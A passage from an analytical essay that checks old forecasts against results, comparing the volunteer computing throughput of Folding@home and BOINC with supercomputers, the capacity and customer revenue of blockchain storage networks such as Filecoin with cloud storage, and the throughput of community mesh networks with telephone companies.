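A rough calculation suggests why paying PC owners was so hard. Anderson and Fedak's figures for 2006 imply 0.29 billion FLOP/s of sustained computing per participating machine, worth about $12 a year at the Amazon price that Anderson later used for comparison. If the work made a PC draw an extra 50 watts for two-thirds of the year, the electricity would cost about $30 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Computing was more expensive in 2000, but PCs were also slower. A volunteer may not notice the electricity bill, or may be happy to pay it for cancer research, but someone who joins for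 the money will soon work out that the electricity costs more than the computing is worth.

Pooling an organisation's own machines was easier, because the owner already trusts them and pays for their electricity. The Condor software had done this with office workstations since the 1980s. But one organisation owns all the machines, so these systems fail Shirky's test.

### From hardware to sustained computing

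The start-ups and the forecasters tended to count the hardware people owned. Anderson and Fedak's study of about 332,000 SETI@home computers in February 2006 shows how much of it a project could use:

| Step | Share remaining after the step | TeraFLOP/s left |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of all the processors in a short test | | 535 |
| The BOINC program is running | 81% | 433 |
| The owner's settings allow it to work | 84% | 364 |
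| Other programs leave the processor free | 90% | 327 |
| Each job is done at least twice | about 50% | 164 |
| The volunteer's other projects take their share | 92% | 150 |

The measured rate was lower still, at 95.5 teraFLOP/s, or 18% of the starting figure. Short speed tests usually overstate a processor's performance, which may explain much of the remaining gap.

Computers also kept leaving the pool. They stayed for 91 days on average, not counting those still active, so keeping the pool at 332,000 took roughly 3,600 new computers a day (332,000 divided by 91). Arrivals jumped after publicity and then fell back. A project could therefore peak during a burst of news coverage and lose most of its computers within a year.

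Ownership of SETI@home's computers was less concentrated than file sharing on Gnutella. The 1% of SETI@home users with more than ten machines supplied 14% of its computers, whereas 1% of Gnutella's computers offered 37% of the files. Volunteer computing's weakness was retaining participants, since those who joined shared the work fairly widely.

### Folding@home against the fastest machines

Folding@home came closest to fulfilling the forecast. The table sets its reported speed beside that of the fastest supercomputer of the day, in petaFLOP/s:

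| Date | Folding@home | Fastest supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 1 | 0.28 (BlueGene/L) |
| February 2009 | 5 | 1.1 (Roadrunner) |
| November 2011 | 6 | 10.5 (K computer) |
| September 2013 | 9 | 33.9 (Tianhe-2) |
| 25 March 2020 | 768 | 149 (Summit) |
| October 2025 | 12.9 | 1,742 (El Capitan) |

The 2007 lead owed much to owners of Sony's PlayStation 3, whose processor suited the calculations. Sony ended its support in 2012. The much larger lead in 2020 came from the pandemic, when Folding@home turned to the new coronavirus and grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months.

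The best-known figure for that spring is 2.43 exaFLOP/s, in April 2020, which the project described as more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. Epoch AI uses it to estimate how large an internet-wide training run could become. Several counting choices made the figure so high.

One difference is the unit. Folding@home reports both "native" FLOP, which the table uses, and "x86" FLOP, which the 2.43 exaFLOP/s figure uses. The x86 count estimates how many operations an ordinary PC processor would need for the same result. Folding@home's *FLOPS* gives the example of a graphics chip that calculates an exponential in one native FLOP, which counts as 20 x86 FLOP. Most operations are simple additions and multiplications that count the same in both units, so the x86 total is only about twice the native one.

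The estimate also depends on the time window. AnandTech's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (2020) explained that the project's website counted every device that had returned work in the previous 50 days, although they were never all running at once. Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices active within three days, assumed slow processors, and estimated a peak of 1.01 exaFLOP/s, also in x86 units. Their assumptions imply roughly half an exaFLOP/s in native units, still more than twice Summit's theoretical maximum. The top 500 supercomputers together had a measured speed of about 1.65 exaFLOP/s, so the claim that Folding@home passed all of them combined depends on the website's method.

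Changes to the website may also have exaggerated how fast the network grew. In *F@H OS Stats*, a thread on the project's forum, a user reported that the total jumped overnight from 47 to 474 petaFLOP/s when the statistics page changed its format. The project announced 470 petaFLOP/s on 20 March 2020. If that announcement reflected the same jump, part of that month's surge came from the new way of counting.

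Some of the capacity also sat idle, because the part of the system that the scientists ran had not grown to match the million volunteers who had joined. Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than Top 500 Supercomputers Combined* (2020) reported that the project could not prepare jobs fast enough to keep everyone's computer busy. Its director, Greg Bowman, wrote that results were arriving at about six terabytes an hour and that staff had shifted some of their effort from setting up new simulations to clearing server space.

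By October 2025 the network had fallen to 24.8 petaFLOP/s in x86 units, about a fortieth of Zimmerman and colleagues' peak figure and a hundredth of the website's. They estimated that the network grew around 100-fold during the pandemic, which implies roughly 10 petaFLOP/s beforehand, so nearly all of the surge has gone.

Supercomputers kept growing in the meantime. TOP500 (2026), the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, put China's LineShine first in June 2026, at 2.198 exaFLOP/s. The list's 500 machines total 18.74 exaFLOP/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and the hundredth runs at 21.85 petaFLOP/s. Folding@home's x86 figure would put it just inside the top hundred, but its native figure would not. Both figures are roughly a thousandth of the list's total.

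These comparisons also mix different kinds of arithmetic. TOP500 ranks machines by LINPACK, which solves a very large set of equations with 64-bit numbers, while Folding@home's estimates for graphics chips assume less precise 32-bit numbers. A supercomputer's measured speed depends on the test too, and HPCG requires moving much more data than LINPACK. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine at 22 petaFLOP/s, 1% of its LINPACK score. Volunteers' machines could hardly run such a test as one system, because the processors must exchange partial results at every step.

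Folding@home's staff wrote "We complement supercomputers" in an April 2020 announcement quoted by Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). The supercomputer Summit ran short calculations on thousands of chips at once, while volunteers' computers ran longer ones in small pieces.

The laboratory's university, the University of Pennsylvania, has since bought a cluster with 248 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Folding@home's *Server move and brief outage*. The chips' theoretical maximum is about 20 petaFLOP/s of 32-bit arithmetic, more than the whole volunteer network's native figure, though many research groups share them and no program reaches that maximum.

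### The volunteers drift away

BOINC had no comparable surge. Early volunteer projects attracted about a million people between 1999 and 2001, when newspapers and television covered SETI@home heavily. Anderson wrote that about 200,000 were left by 2018, most of them middle-aged men who worked in information technology. By November 2021, BOINC had about 34,000 volunteers with 136,000 computers. These supplied about 20 petaFLOP/s, down from 93 in 2018.

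Anderson blamed BOINC's design more than the public. Each project was a separate brand that had to find its own volunteers, who tended to stay with the projects they knew, so a scientist who set up a new one might get no computing power. Intel, Samsung and the phone maker HTC each promoted their own version of the program, but none brought a lasting increase. Device makers also controlled access to newer hardware. Apple, for example, kept BOINC off the iPhone because its rules bar apps that download and run programs. Anderson's group responded with Science United, which lets volunteers choose a field of science and assigns their computers to projects, but the later figures show no recovery.

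SETI@home stopped sending out work on 31 March 2020, just as Folding@home was reaching its peak. The SETI@home team said it had analysed all the data it needed for now, and that running the network took time away from studying the results. The project was short of scientists' time, as Folding@home was when its servers were full.

### What the volunteers achieved

SETI@home's volunteers produced about 12 billion detections. The team needed years to filter out radio interference and narrow the detections to about 100 signals worth a second look. In 2025 it began checking those with China's FAST radio telescope. It has not confirmed a signal from another civilisation, but it did search a large part of the sky more sensitively than earlier searches had.

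Other projects had more definite results. Einstein@Home discovered new pulsars, and the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, which volunteers have run since 1996, has repeatedly found the largest known prime number. In October 2024 it announced one with 41 million digits. The project was still open to everyone, but Luke Durant found this prime by running its software on thousands of graphics chips rented from cloud companies' data centres in 17 countries.

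Folding@home's data has contributed to more than 200 scientific papers. In 2010 its researchers combined many short runs to model 1.5 milliseconds of a small protein's folding, about a thousand times longer than earlier simulations. The pandemic runs simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of motion across dozens of proteins. They showed the coronavirus's spike opening much wider than in laboratory images, which explained how an antibody could attach to a spot that is buried in those images. They also revealed more than 50 "cryptic pockets", hollows that appear only while a protein moves and might fit a drug. COVID Moonshot, an international effort to design a patent-free antiviral drug, used the data.

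AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein shapes, did not make Folding@home's work obsolete. AlphaFold uses a protein's chain of amino acids to predict the shape it settles into, while Folding@home simulates how the protein gets there and how it moves afterwards. For example, a correct picture of the closed spike protein would not reveal the buried spot. Folding@home accepts that AI has largely solved structure prediction and now uses the predicted shapes as starting points for its simulations. AlphaFold competed more directly with Rosetta@home, a BOINC project that used volunteers' computers to search for proteins' final shapes.

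AI may also take over some of the simulation. BioEmu, a model from Microsoft, generates the range of shapes that a protein adopts with a fraction of the computation needed to simulate them. A large part of its training data came from Folding@home's volunteers, according to the project's *FAH is enabling AI developments*. In the project's own tests, BioEmu reproduced some features of the simulations and missed others. Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) counts the model among the project's successes, along with new leads on drugs against cancer and Ebola. It also reports that cuts to US research grants had disrupted the year.

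### Grading the forecasts

Volunteers could at times outperform any supercomputer, as forecast, on calculations that split into independent pieces, but the forecast that their lead would keep growing proved wrong within about a year. Even in the spring of 2020, volunteer computing did not displace supercomputers. Supercomputer centres kept their users and budgets, and no large class of their work moved to home computers.

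Volunteer computing as a whole gets the grade "niche". It has lasted more than 25 years and produced science that its researchers could not otherwise have afforded, but its share of the world's computing has been small and mostly shrinking. The companies that tried to sell the public's idle computer time get "closure". There was also some absorption, since businesses pooled their own PCs and the Texas Advanced Computing Center, a supercomputer centre, built a system to pass suitable jobs to BOINC volunteers.

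Anderson's 2018 estimate that volunteers could soon supply hundreds of exaFLOP/s had no deadline, so it cannot strictly be proved wrong. But the 20 petaFLOP/s that BOINC supplied in 2021 was about one five-thousandth of even 100 exaFLOP/s, and less than BOINC was supplying when Anderson made the estimate.

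## Did blockchain storage displace cloud providers?

The start-ups that bought idle computer time around 2000 had to pay PC owners out of what customers would spend, which probably did not cover the electricity. From 2014, Storj, Sia, Filecoin and Arweave tried a similar plan with disk space and a new source of money. Each created its own cryptocurrency and used a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Founders could sell some of the tokens to raise funds, and the networks could pay disk suppliers in tokens.

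The incumbents were cloud storage companies, above all Amazon, whose S3 service has rented out storage since 2006. Blockchain storage networks pay contributors, so they are also a test of Gensyn's explanation of why volunteer projects stayed small.

### What the founders promised

Storj's founder made the boldest claims about price and size. In *Featured Startup Pitch* (November 2014), Wilkinson promised storage that would be 10 to 100 times cheaper than existing cloud services, as well as faster and more secure. He used the idle-resource argument, estimating that ordinary people's hard drives had 26 times as much free space as the five largest cloud companies were using. He said that with "mass adoption" Storj could become the biggest cloud storage network in the world, but he set no date. Investors were less excited at first. Storj's token sale that August had raised 910 bitcoins against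 a goal of 9,800 (Pick, 2015, *Storj*).

Sia's founders were more modest in writing. In *Sia*, Vorick and Champine (2014) said they intended to compete with existing storage "at both the P2P and enterprise level". The page for Epicenter's podcast *Sia* later described David Vorick's aim as a more private alternative to Amazon Web Services that would also outperform it. *Meet Sia, A User-Owned Amazon S3 Challenger*, an admirer's article, put Sia's price at about $1 per terabyte per month, against $23 on S3.

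Protocol Labs, founded by Juan Benet, created Filecoin. Its white paper, *Filecoin* (2017), opens with the claim that "centralized proprietary services are being replaced with decentralized open ones". Filecoin's token sale that year raised $257 million. By 2020 CoinDesk was writing that Filecoin would challenge Amazon and Google.

*Arweave*, by Williams, Diordiiev and colleagues, instead proposed permanent data storage that customers would buy with a single payment. This was more a new product than a forecast that Amazon would lose its business.

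All of these people stood to gain if others believed them. Vorick and Champine's company, for instance, was to hold about 88% of a second token whose holders would collect a 3.9% fee on every Sia storage contract.

### How a provider proves that it still has the file

A stranger paid to store a file could delete it and hope that nobody asks for it back. Sia uses random checks to discourage this. The customer's software splits the file into segments and combines their digital fingerprints into one, which goes on the blockchain. At regular intervals, the host must publish a randomly chosen segment, along with enough of the other fingerprints for anyone to confirm that it belongs to the file. The host is paid for each correct answer and penalized for each missed one.

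A host that kept a fraction *p* of the file passes *n* checks in a row with probability *pⁿ*. If it kept half, its chance of passing ten checks is less than one in a thousand. If it kept 99%, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks but less than a 1% chance of passing 500.

The checks cannot force a host to stay online or hand over the file. Vorick and Champine therefore recommended erasure codes, which split a file into many pieces so that any large enough subset can rebuild it. If each host is online 90% of the time, three full copies will all be offline one time in a thousand. Thirty pieces, any ten of which can rebuild the file, take up the same disk space, and the chance that fewer than ten are online is about six in a quadrillion. This calculation assumes that hosts fail independently, which would not be true if many of them rented machines from the same company.

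Filecoin had a further problem, because it rewards storage space itself. A provider could register the same disk several times over, or several providers could share one copy of a file. Hacking Distributed (2018) explained the difficulty: three honest servers with a copy each look the same as three cheats with one copy between them, since any of the cheats can fetch the answer from a partner. Filecoin's solution works as follows:

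1. The provider sets aside disk space in units called sectors, usually of 32 gibibytes (about 34 gigabytes). It fills them with customers' files or, if it has none, with filler, and deposits some of Filecoin's token, FIL, as collateral.
2. It then "seals" each sector, a slow calculation that scrambles the contents in a way specific to that provider and that sector. Two sealed copies of the same file therefore have different contents, and a cheat cannot use one to answer questions about the other.
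3. It publishes a *proof of replication*, a short piece of data that lets anyone confirm that it did the sealing correctly.
4. Every 24 hours it must answer questions about randomly chosen parts of its sealed sectors, too quickly to redo the sealing. Providers that fail lose money.
5. Every 30 seconds a lottery selects a few providers to add the next entries to the ledger, and the winners receive newly created FIL. A provider's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the network's storage.

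Sealing requires a powerful graphics chip and far more memory than a home PC has. Most Filecoin providers are therefore small data-centre businesses, not the laptop owners with spare disk space whom Wilkinson had in mind.

### Rewards for empty disks

In *IPFS, CoinList, and the Filecoin ICO with Juan Benet and Dalton Caldwell*, a June 2017 Y Combinator interview, Benet explained why he wanted Filecoin to award new coins by lottery. Bitcoin had got people around the world to amass enormous computing power by paying them in new coins. Filecoin would use the same incentive to gather storage, which the network could then sell. He thought peer-to-peer companies had done so badly between about 2003 and 2009 partly because of the rise of the cloud, their association with copyright infringement, and the lack of a trustworthy digital currency.

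So supply was supposed to come first, and the lottery did not require customers to follow. According to the white paper, a provider's power would be proportional to "active storage" that serves clients. But on the network that opened in October 2020, sectors full of filler counted too, so a provider with 1% of the network's power received about 1% of the new tokens whether it stored client data or random numbers. Helium, a network of privately owned radio hotspots, had a similar reward design.

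Filecoin's developers tried to steer rewards towards useful data through a scheme called Fil+. Human reviewers approve data, and sectors that hold approved data count ten times as much in the lottery. If approved data fills a share *v* of all capacity, it earns *10v / (1 + 9v)* of the rewards. When *v* is 3%, approved data earns 24% and empty disks earn the other 76%. When *v* is 36%, approved data earns 85%.

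The reviewers do not require anyone to pay for the storage, however. Approved data multiplies a provider's rewards by ten, so the provider can profit from storing it free, or even from paying its owner. The amount of data on Filecoin is therefore a poor guide to how many people want to buy storage there. Even the statistics on paid storage can include deals that cost almost nothing. Filecoin Foundation's *Filecoin Ecosystem Metrics Roundup* counts a deal as paid if it costs more than 0.001 FIL, which was less than a tenth of a US cent at the token's price of about 90 cents in April 2026.

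Sia is a useful comparison to Filecoin because its hosts earn money only from customers' contracts, while its newly issued coins go to the people who maintain the ledger. Sia's hosts have offered petabytes of space, and Filecoin's providers offered thousands of times more.

### Capacity, stored data and paying customers

Filecoin's capacity peaked at more than 15 exbibytes (EiB) in 2022. One EiB is about 1.15 billion gigabytes, or 1,024 pebibytes (PiB). Most of the later figures come from the research firm Messari, as reported by ChainCatcher in *Messari releases Filecoin Q3 report* (2025), The Upload in *Network Insights From Messari's Q2 2024 Filecoin Report*, and MEXC. The figures for customers' payments come from *Filecoin Network 2026 Overview & Update* (Chan, 2026).

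| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Committed capacity | more than 15 EiB (2022) | 3.0 EiB (third quarter of 2025) |
| Share of capacity in use | 23% (first quarter of 2024) | 36% (third quarter of 2025) |
| Data stored | 1,120 PiB (second quarter of 2025) | 1,110 PiB (third quarter of 2025) |
| New storage deals per day | 3.4 PiB (second quarter of 2025) | 2.8 PiB (third quarter of 2025) |
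| Payments through Filecoin Pay, at a yearly rate | $663 (January 2026) | $59,327 (end of August 2026) |

Promoters tend to quote the rising share of Filecoin's capacity in use. It rose from 32% to 36% between the second and third quarters of 2025 because providers withdrew a tenth of the capacity, while the amount of data stored fell by 1%. MEXC took the rise as a sign that the remaining capacity was serving "real workloads rather than subsidy-driven storage". *Filecoin Storage Utilization Hits 36% as Verified Deals Dominate in Q3 2025*, also from MEXC, weakens that reading, because verified deals earn the tenfold bonus.

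Fee income was also small. Filecoin's network fees came to about $793,000 in the third quarter of 2025, and 99.5% of that, all but roughly $4,000, was penalties on providers.

Filecoin Pay, which opened in early 2026, is the clearest measure of customer spending because it records payments on the blockchain. In August, 119 customers were paying at a combined rate of $59,327 a year, or about $500 each. At $4.99 per terabyte per month, the price of Fil One, a service that runs on Filecoin, that would buy about 990 terabytes, less than a thousandth of the data on the network. Filecoin Pay leaves out some customers, because companies such as Akave sell storage built on Filecoin and settle the bills elsewhere. Still, Chan expected providers to earn about 22 million FIL a year in newly issued tokens, called block rewards. At the April price, those were worth around $20 million, more than 300 times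 what customers were paying through Filecoin Pay.

Amazon says S3 holds hundreds of exabytes. Filecoin holds 1.25 exabytes, well under 1% of that, and its total includes repeat copies of the same files. Amazon does not publish S3's revenue. Its whole cloud division, which sells much besides storage, took in about $108 billion in 2024.

Backblaze, a small storage company with its own data centres, is a fairer comparison. In June 2026 it signed a five-year, $335 million deal with the AI cloud company CoreWeave (Mellor, 2026, *Backblaze gets $335 million CoreWeave bonanza*). That is $67 million a year from one customer, more than 1,100 times the Filecoin Pay figure, and the "multi-exabyte" contract covers more data than the whole of Filecoin. Backblaze's second-quarter revenue rose 18% from a year earlier (Mellor, 2026, *Growth accelerates at Backblaze*).

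In *Triumph Of Greed Over Arithmetic* (DSHR's Blog, 2018), the computer scientist David Rosenthal, an early sceptic, calculated how much cloud storage Filecoin's token buyers could have bought with their $257 million. If Amazon's prices kept falling by 15% a year, the money would have stored 174 petabytes for ten years on a cheaper class of S3. At Backblaze's prices, it would have stored 428 petabytes. Filecoin would have to store at least that much for a decade to break even. By 2025 it held about three times the larger amount, so Rosenthal's doubts about volume look too strong. But the decade is not up, and his calculation assumed that someone would value the storage at the market price.

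The smaller networks have had a harder time. On 26 July 2026, Storj filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts under court supervision (Winter, 2026, *Storj announces voluntary financial restructuring to resolve legacy liabilities*). The same day, Winter (2026) wrote in *An open letter to the Storj token community* that obligations on this scale "cannot be outgrown; they can only be resolved". Storj's network was still operating normally. Nebulous, the company behind Sia, renamed itself Skynet Labs before closing in 2022, and a non-profit foundation now maintains the Sia network.

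### What a terabyte costs

Suppose that a customer stores one terabyte for a month and downloads all of it once. At list prices, two of these networks compare with Amazon as follows:

| Service | Storage | One full download | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | $23 | about $90 | spread over at least three data centres, in the price |
| Fil One, on Filecoin | $4.99 | no charge | in the price, with the same advertised durability as S3 |
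| Arweave | about $16,000, paid once for permanent storage | no network fee | 20 or more, in the price |

At these prices, S3 costs about 23 times as much as Fil One, which is within Wilkinson's range of 10 to 100, although he was talking about Storj. Most of the difference comes from Amazon's charge for downloads. For a customer who never retrieves the data, S3 costs less than five times as much.

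Decentralization may have little to do with the low prices. Rosenthal's 2018 figure for Backblaze, six cents per gigabyte per year, is $5 per terabyte per month, a cent more than Fil One charged eight years later. So customers could already avoid Amazon's prices by using an ordinary company. Filecoin's providers also receive block rewards, which may let them charge less than they spend on storage. Computerworld reported that the prices Storj announced around 2019 were less than half those of the big cloud companies, but Storj had promised a tenfold saving.

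Arweave's price looks much higher than the others because it covers permanent storage. Permaweb Journal, a publication that favours Arweave, divides the $16,000 price by the $276 a year that S3 costs and concludes that Arweave breaks even after 58 years. This assumes that Amazon never cuts its prices. If they fell by 15% a year, as Rosenthal assumed, storing the terabyte on S3 forever would cost $276 / 0.15 = $1,840, and Arweave would never become the cheaper option. S3 would cost more in the long run only if its price fell by less than about 1.7% a year.

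The journal objects that the comparison overlooks how Arweave distributes the customer's payment. About 5% goes to storage providers immediately, and the rest goes into an endowment that pays them gradually. The journal estimates that providers earn the equivalent of $0.25 to $1 per terabyte per month. This may make the network sustainable if storage keeps getting cheaper and the token keeps its value, but the customer still pays $16,000.

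### How much of IPFS runs in commercial clouds

Before Filecoin, Protocol Labs built the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a free network for sharing files. An IPFS address is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, whereas a web address gives the file's location. Any computer with a copy can therefore supply the file, and the recipient can check that nobody has altered it. Thousands of computers share an index of who has which file. IPFS does not pay these computers, and Protocol Labs designed Filecoin to add payment.

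To find out who runs these computers, Balduf, Keizer and colleagues mapped the index 101 times between 18 April and 26 May 2023 by requesting each server's list of other servers (*The Cloud Strikes Back*, 2023). They found an average of 25,772 servers each time and looked up their internet addresses in a database of cloud companies' addresses. On average, 79.6% of the servers were in commercial clouds, 18.6% were outside them, and the rest had addresses of both kinds. Three cloud companies hosted 51.9% of the servers, and the largest, Choopa, hosted 29.3%.

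An earlier study, *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022), found servers in 152 countries and put the cloud's share below 3%. Balduf and colleagues attributed the difference largely to the earlier team's counting method, which pooled every internet address seen over many passes and calculated the share that belonged to cloud companies. Suppose a network has one cloud server with a fixed address and one home computer that gets a new address every day. After 30 days the list holds 31 addresses, of which only one, or 3%, is in a cloud, even though half the network was in a cloud on any given day. When Balduf and colleagues counted their own data by address, the cloud share fell from 79.6% to 39.9%.

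Their main figure covers only the index servers, which must accept connections from strangers. Most home routers block these connections, so the count misses many home computers. The team therefore also looked up which computers offered 5.6 million items of content over 28 days. Of these computers, 45% were in clouds and 36% were behind routers, and about 80% of those behind routers relied on a cloud machine to relay connections. Nearly 95% of the items were available from at least one cloud computer. 23% were available only from cloud computers, so about 77% were available from at least one computer outside the cloud.

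Protocol Labs helped fund this study, although the findings were unflattering to the company. They also matter for Shirky's question about who owns the hardware. Thousands of people may each control their own IPFS server, but if they rent the machines, much of the hardware belongs to the kind of company the network was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The case for the networks

Revenue is arguably the wrong measure for an archive. Filecoin (2026) reports that in 2025 the network took in material for long-term preservation from the Smithsonian, MIT Open Learning and the Digital Public Library of America, and was chosen to store petabytes of simulation data from Cornell astrophysicists. Slow retrieval matters little for such collections. Filecoin's daily proofs also let outsiders check that the copies still exist, whereas S3's customers have to trust Amazon. However, token rewards probably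 help pay for much of this storage, so the archives depend on the token's value.

Others value resistance to censorship and sanctions. *Towards Decentralised Cloud Storage with IPFS* (2022) notes that IPFS hosts snapshots of Wikipedia for readers whose governments block it. On a panel covered by IBTimes UK, Vorick argued that companies in Russia, China, Turkey, Iraq or Iran could get cloud technology only from American providers, which a US government could order to cut them off. He exaggerated, since Alibaba was already selling cloud services in China, but companies in the other countries did face that risk.

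IPFS is also hard to break apart. When Balduf and colleagues removed 90% of the servers at random in a simulation, 96% of the remaining servers were still connected to one another. Removing the best-connected servers first did more damage, but it still took about 60% of them to split the network completely. The team cautioned that files might become unavailable even if the servers stayed connected. They also did not simulate a few cloud companies shutting out IPFS at once, which is the more relevant danger because three of them host half the servers.

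The newest argument is that the search for paying customers has only just begun. Chan describes 2020 to 2022 as a phase of building capacity, followed by two years of making the network easier to use, and says the goal since 2025 has been paid demand. Filecoin (2026) likewise announces a strategy of shifting "away from growing supply and towards scaling demand". Payments through Filecoin Pay grew almost 90-fold between January and August, or nearly doubled every month. If they kept doing so, they would reach the $67 million a year of Backblaze's CoreWeave contract by about the summer of 2027. However, fast growth is easy from a base as small as $663, and few products keep doubling every month for long.

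Filecoin's developers have also acknowledged that the old rewards did not encourage sales. In September 2026 they accepted a proposal called Solstice, which would give a growing part of the block rewards to services that bring in paying customers. If payments through Filecoin Pay missed their targets, the network would destroy that part instead. Solstice would also end the human review and give every new sector the tenfold weight, so in the providers' own lottery a new sector of filler would count as much as one full of customers' files.

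### Grading the forecasts

None of the four networks displaced a cloud provider. Filecoin's grade is "niche" because it has lasted six years and stores more than an exabyte, but has a tiny share of the storage market and hardly any measurable income from customers. Sia and Arweave are also niches, and Arweave's founders had not forecast much more. Storj is a niche for now, and whether it moves to "closure" depends on the bankruptcy court. Cloudflare, a large content delivery company, offered a public gateway to IPFS for several years, a small case of absorption, but handed it to an independent group in 2024.

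Token payments solved the supply side of the problem that defeated the start-ups of 2000. Within two years of opening, Filecoin had attracted more than 15 exbibytes of disk space, far more than Sia, whose hosts depended on customers. Most of that capacity has since left the network. Wilkinson was probably right that the world had plenty of spare disk space, but customers also wanted reliable service and someone to hold responsible when it failed, and they could already get both cheaply from companies such as Backblaze.

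## Did mesh and community wireless networks displace telephone companies?

Forecasters had a better reason to bet against telephone companies than Wilkinson had to bet against Amazon, because location matters more for radio than for storage. Radio signals fade with distance and weaken as they pass through walls, so a small transmitter in the right house can serve nearby homes better than a large one on a distant tower, and ordinary people control the houses. Most storage customers don't care where their files are kept, so a disk in a spare room has no advantage over one in a warehouse.

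### The forecasts of 2002

In the *Wired* article about frogs and lily pads, Negroponte predicted that millions of "micro-operators", people running their own Wi-Fi access points, would replace the large telephone companies, both wired and wireless. He had made the same argument that July to the Congressional Internet Caucus, a group of US lawmakers. UPI reported him saying that about 150 people used his own access point without affecting his costs or its performance, and that such access points would grow into a "seamless" broadband system. Telephone companies' shares had crashed, and he suggested that they might not recover with the rest of the economy, because companies that build towers and dig ditches for fibre might not be the industry's future.

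Negroponte set no date, but his forecast is easy to check because anyone can see who sells people their connections. He sat on the board of Motorola, which sold equipment to mobile carriers, so he had no obvious financial reason to want the forecast to come true.

His Media Lab colleague Andrew Lippman explained the physics to the same audience by comparing it to a soccer stadium, where thousands of fans can talk at once because each speaks just loudly enough for a neighbour to hear. Lippman and Reed (2003), in *Viral Communications*, turned this idea into a research programme for radios that need no central network and add capacity as they join. They argued that a cellular network is useless until its owner has made the huge investment needed to cover a large area, whereas a Wi-Fi access point is useful to its first buyer. A network of access points could therefore spread one purchase at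 a time. Their main precedent was the personal computer's displacement of the mainframe, which Brukhman also cites. Reed had argued in *Serviceless networking* (2002) that the internet was not a "service", unlike what the Bell System, the old US telephone monopoly, used to sell.

Moore (2002), in *The Corner Internet Network vs. the Cellular Giants*, relayed John Markoff's New York Times report that many Silicon Valley engineers thought they could join tens of thousands of home and coffee-shop connections into "a single anarchic wireless network". Moore noted that the carriers still supplied the underlying landlines, but thought these might begin to go wireless.

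Techdirt considered the landlines a more serious problem, because the people would build only a very short part of the network before the traffic "hops onto the network built by the large phone company". *Lily pads and Rooftops* (2002), a blog post by someone who hoped Negroponte was right, said the lily pads would work only if granting permission to use bandwidth was easy and automatic. Days before the *Wired* article appeared, the BBC had quoted Nokia as calling it "simply stealing" to use bandwidth without the consent of whoever paid for it. Nokia also made a mesh radio that the blogger thought ideal for community networks.

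Conventional Wi-Fi hotspot businesses also struggled. According to an article forwarded to the Interesting People mailing list in December 2002, a new company called Cometa Networks wanted more than 20,000 access points by the end of 2004. It planned to sell the service through telephone and cable companies. Cometa closed in 2004 with a few hundred access points.

### How a mesh passes traffic along

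In an ordinary home, every device talks to one access point, which plugs into a wired line. In a mesh, the access points also talk to one another:

1. Each radio regularly broadcasts a short message announcing itself. Its neighbours keep track of how many of these messages reach them, which tells them how good the link is.
2. The radios pass this information on, so each one can work out which neighbour offers the best route to any other radio.
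3. A radio with data to send hands it to that neighbour, which hands it to the next, until it reaches its destination or a "gateway", a radio with its own internet line.
4. If a radio goes silent, its neighbours stop hearing its messages and choose another route.

Nobody has to plan the routes in a mesh network, and the network repairs itself, but relaying data uses extra airtime. Radios that share a channel and can hear one another have to take turns, and a relay can't receive and send on the same channel at once. If each link can carry 6 megabits per second, roughly what the Wi-Fi of 2002 managed in practice, one relay in the middle halves the speed to 3, because every bit uses the channel twice. Two relays cut it to a third, or 2 megabits per second. In longer chains, radios far enough apart can transmit at the same time, so the speed levels off.

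| Links between sender and receiver | Speed (megabits per second) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| Long chain, with perfect timing | 1.5 |
| Long chain, with ordinary Wi-Fi | about 0.9 |

The last two rows use results from Jinyang Li and colleagues at MIT, who calculated in 2001 that a long chain could carry at most a quarter of a single link's speed. In their simulations, ordinary Wi-Fi radios achieved about a seventh, because they interfered with one another and wasted time waiting.

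Some of the same researchers then built a real mesh, Roofnet, with 37 radios in volunteers' homes in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They reported in 2005 that an average pair of radios could exchange 0.63 megabits per second over a route of about three links, roughly a third of the ideal figure in the table. That was comparable to a basic home broadband line at the time, so a small mesh was a reasonable substitute for one.

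Lippman and Reed were right that a denser network of quieter radios can carry more traffic in total. But Piyush Gupta and P. R. Kumar had shown in 2000 that when messages cross the whole network, the total grows only with about the square root of the number of radios. Many radios have to relay each message, which uses up their capacity. Going from 100 radios to 10,000 multiplies the total by ten and the number of users by a hundred, so each user gets a tenth as much. Theorists later showed that radios that cooperate closely enough, somewhat as Lippman and Reed proposed, could in principle do much better, but nobody has built such a network at the scale of a city.

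Relaying also adds delay, as Lippman and Reed acknowledged. If each link spans 100 metres, a message crossing a city 10 kilometres wide needs 100 links. At three milliseconds per link, the trip takes 0.3 seconds each way, long enough to make a phone call awkward. To reduce this delay, they proposed repeating the radio signal as it arrived, without waiting for a whole packet of data.

### Why a mesh needs a wired exit

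People mostly use a connection to reach distant websites and services, so almost all traffic in a mesh goes through the gateways, and the radios beside a gateway carry everyone's data. If 50 households share a gateway that can handle 20 megabits per second, each gets 0.4 megabits per second when all of them are busy, and adding relays doesn't increase that share.

Adding gateways to a mesh helps because it shortens the routes and splits the load. But every gateway needs a wired line, usually from a telephone or cable company, and once every house has one, the mesh has nothing left to relay. Most homes in rich countries ended up with a company's line to the building and the owner's Wi-Fi for the last few metres. Meshes make most sense where wired lines are scarce.

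### guifi.net and Freifunk

In 2004 the usual operators did not offer broadband in much of Osona, a largely rural county in Catalonia, so neighbours linked their houses, farms and offices with cheap Wi-Fi routers. GISWatch's *guifi.net*, written by members of the network, describes how this grew into what may be the world's largest community network. It had more than 27,000 working nodes by about 2015, more than 35,000 by August 2018 and more than 37,000 by 2021. Growth slowed a good deal, to only about 6% in the roughly three years to 2021.

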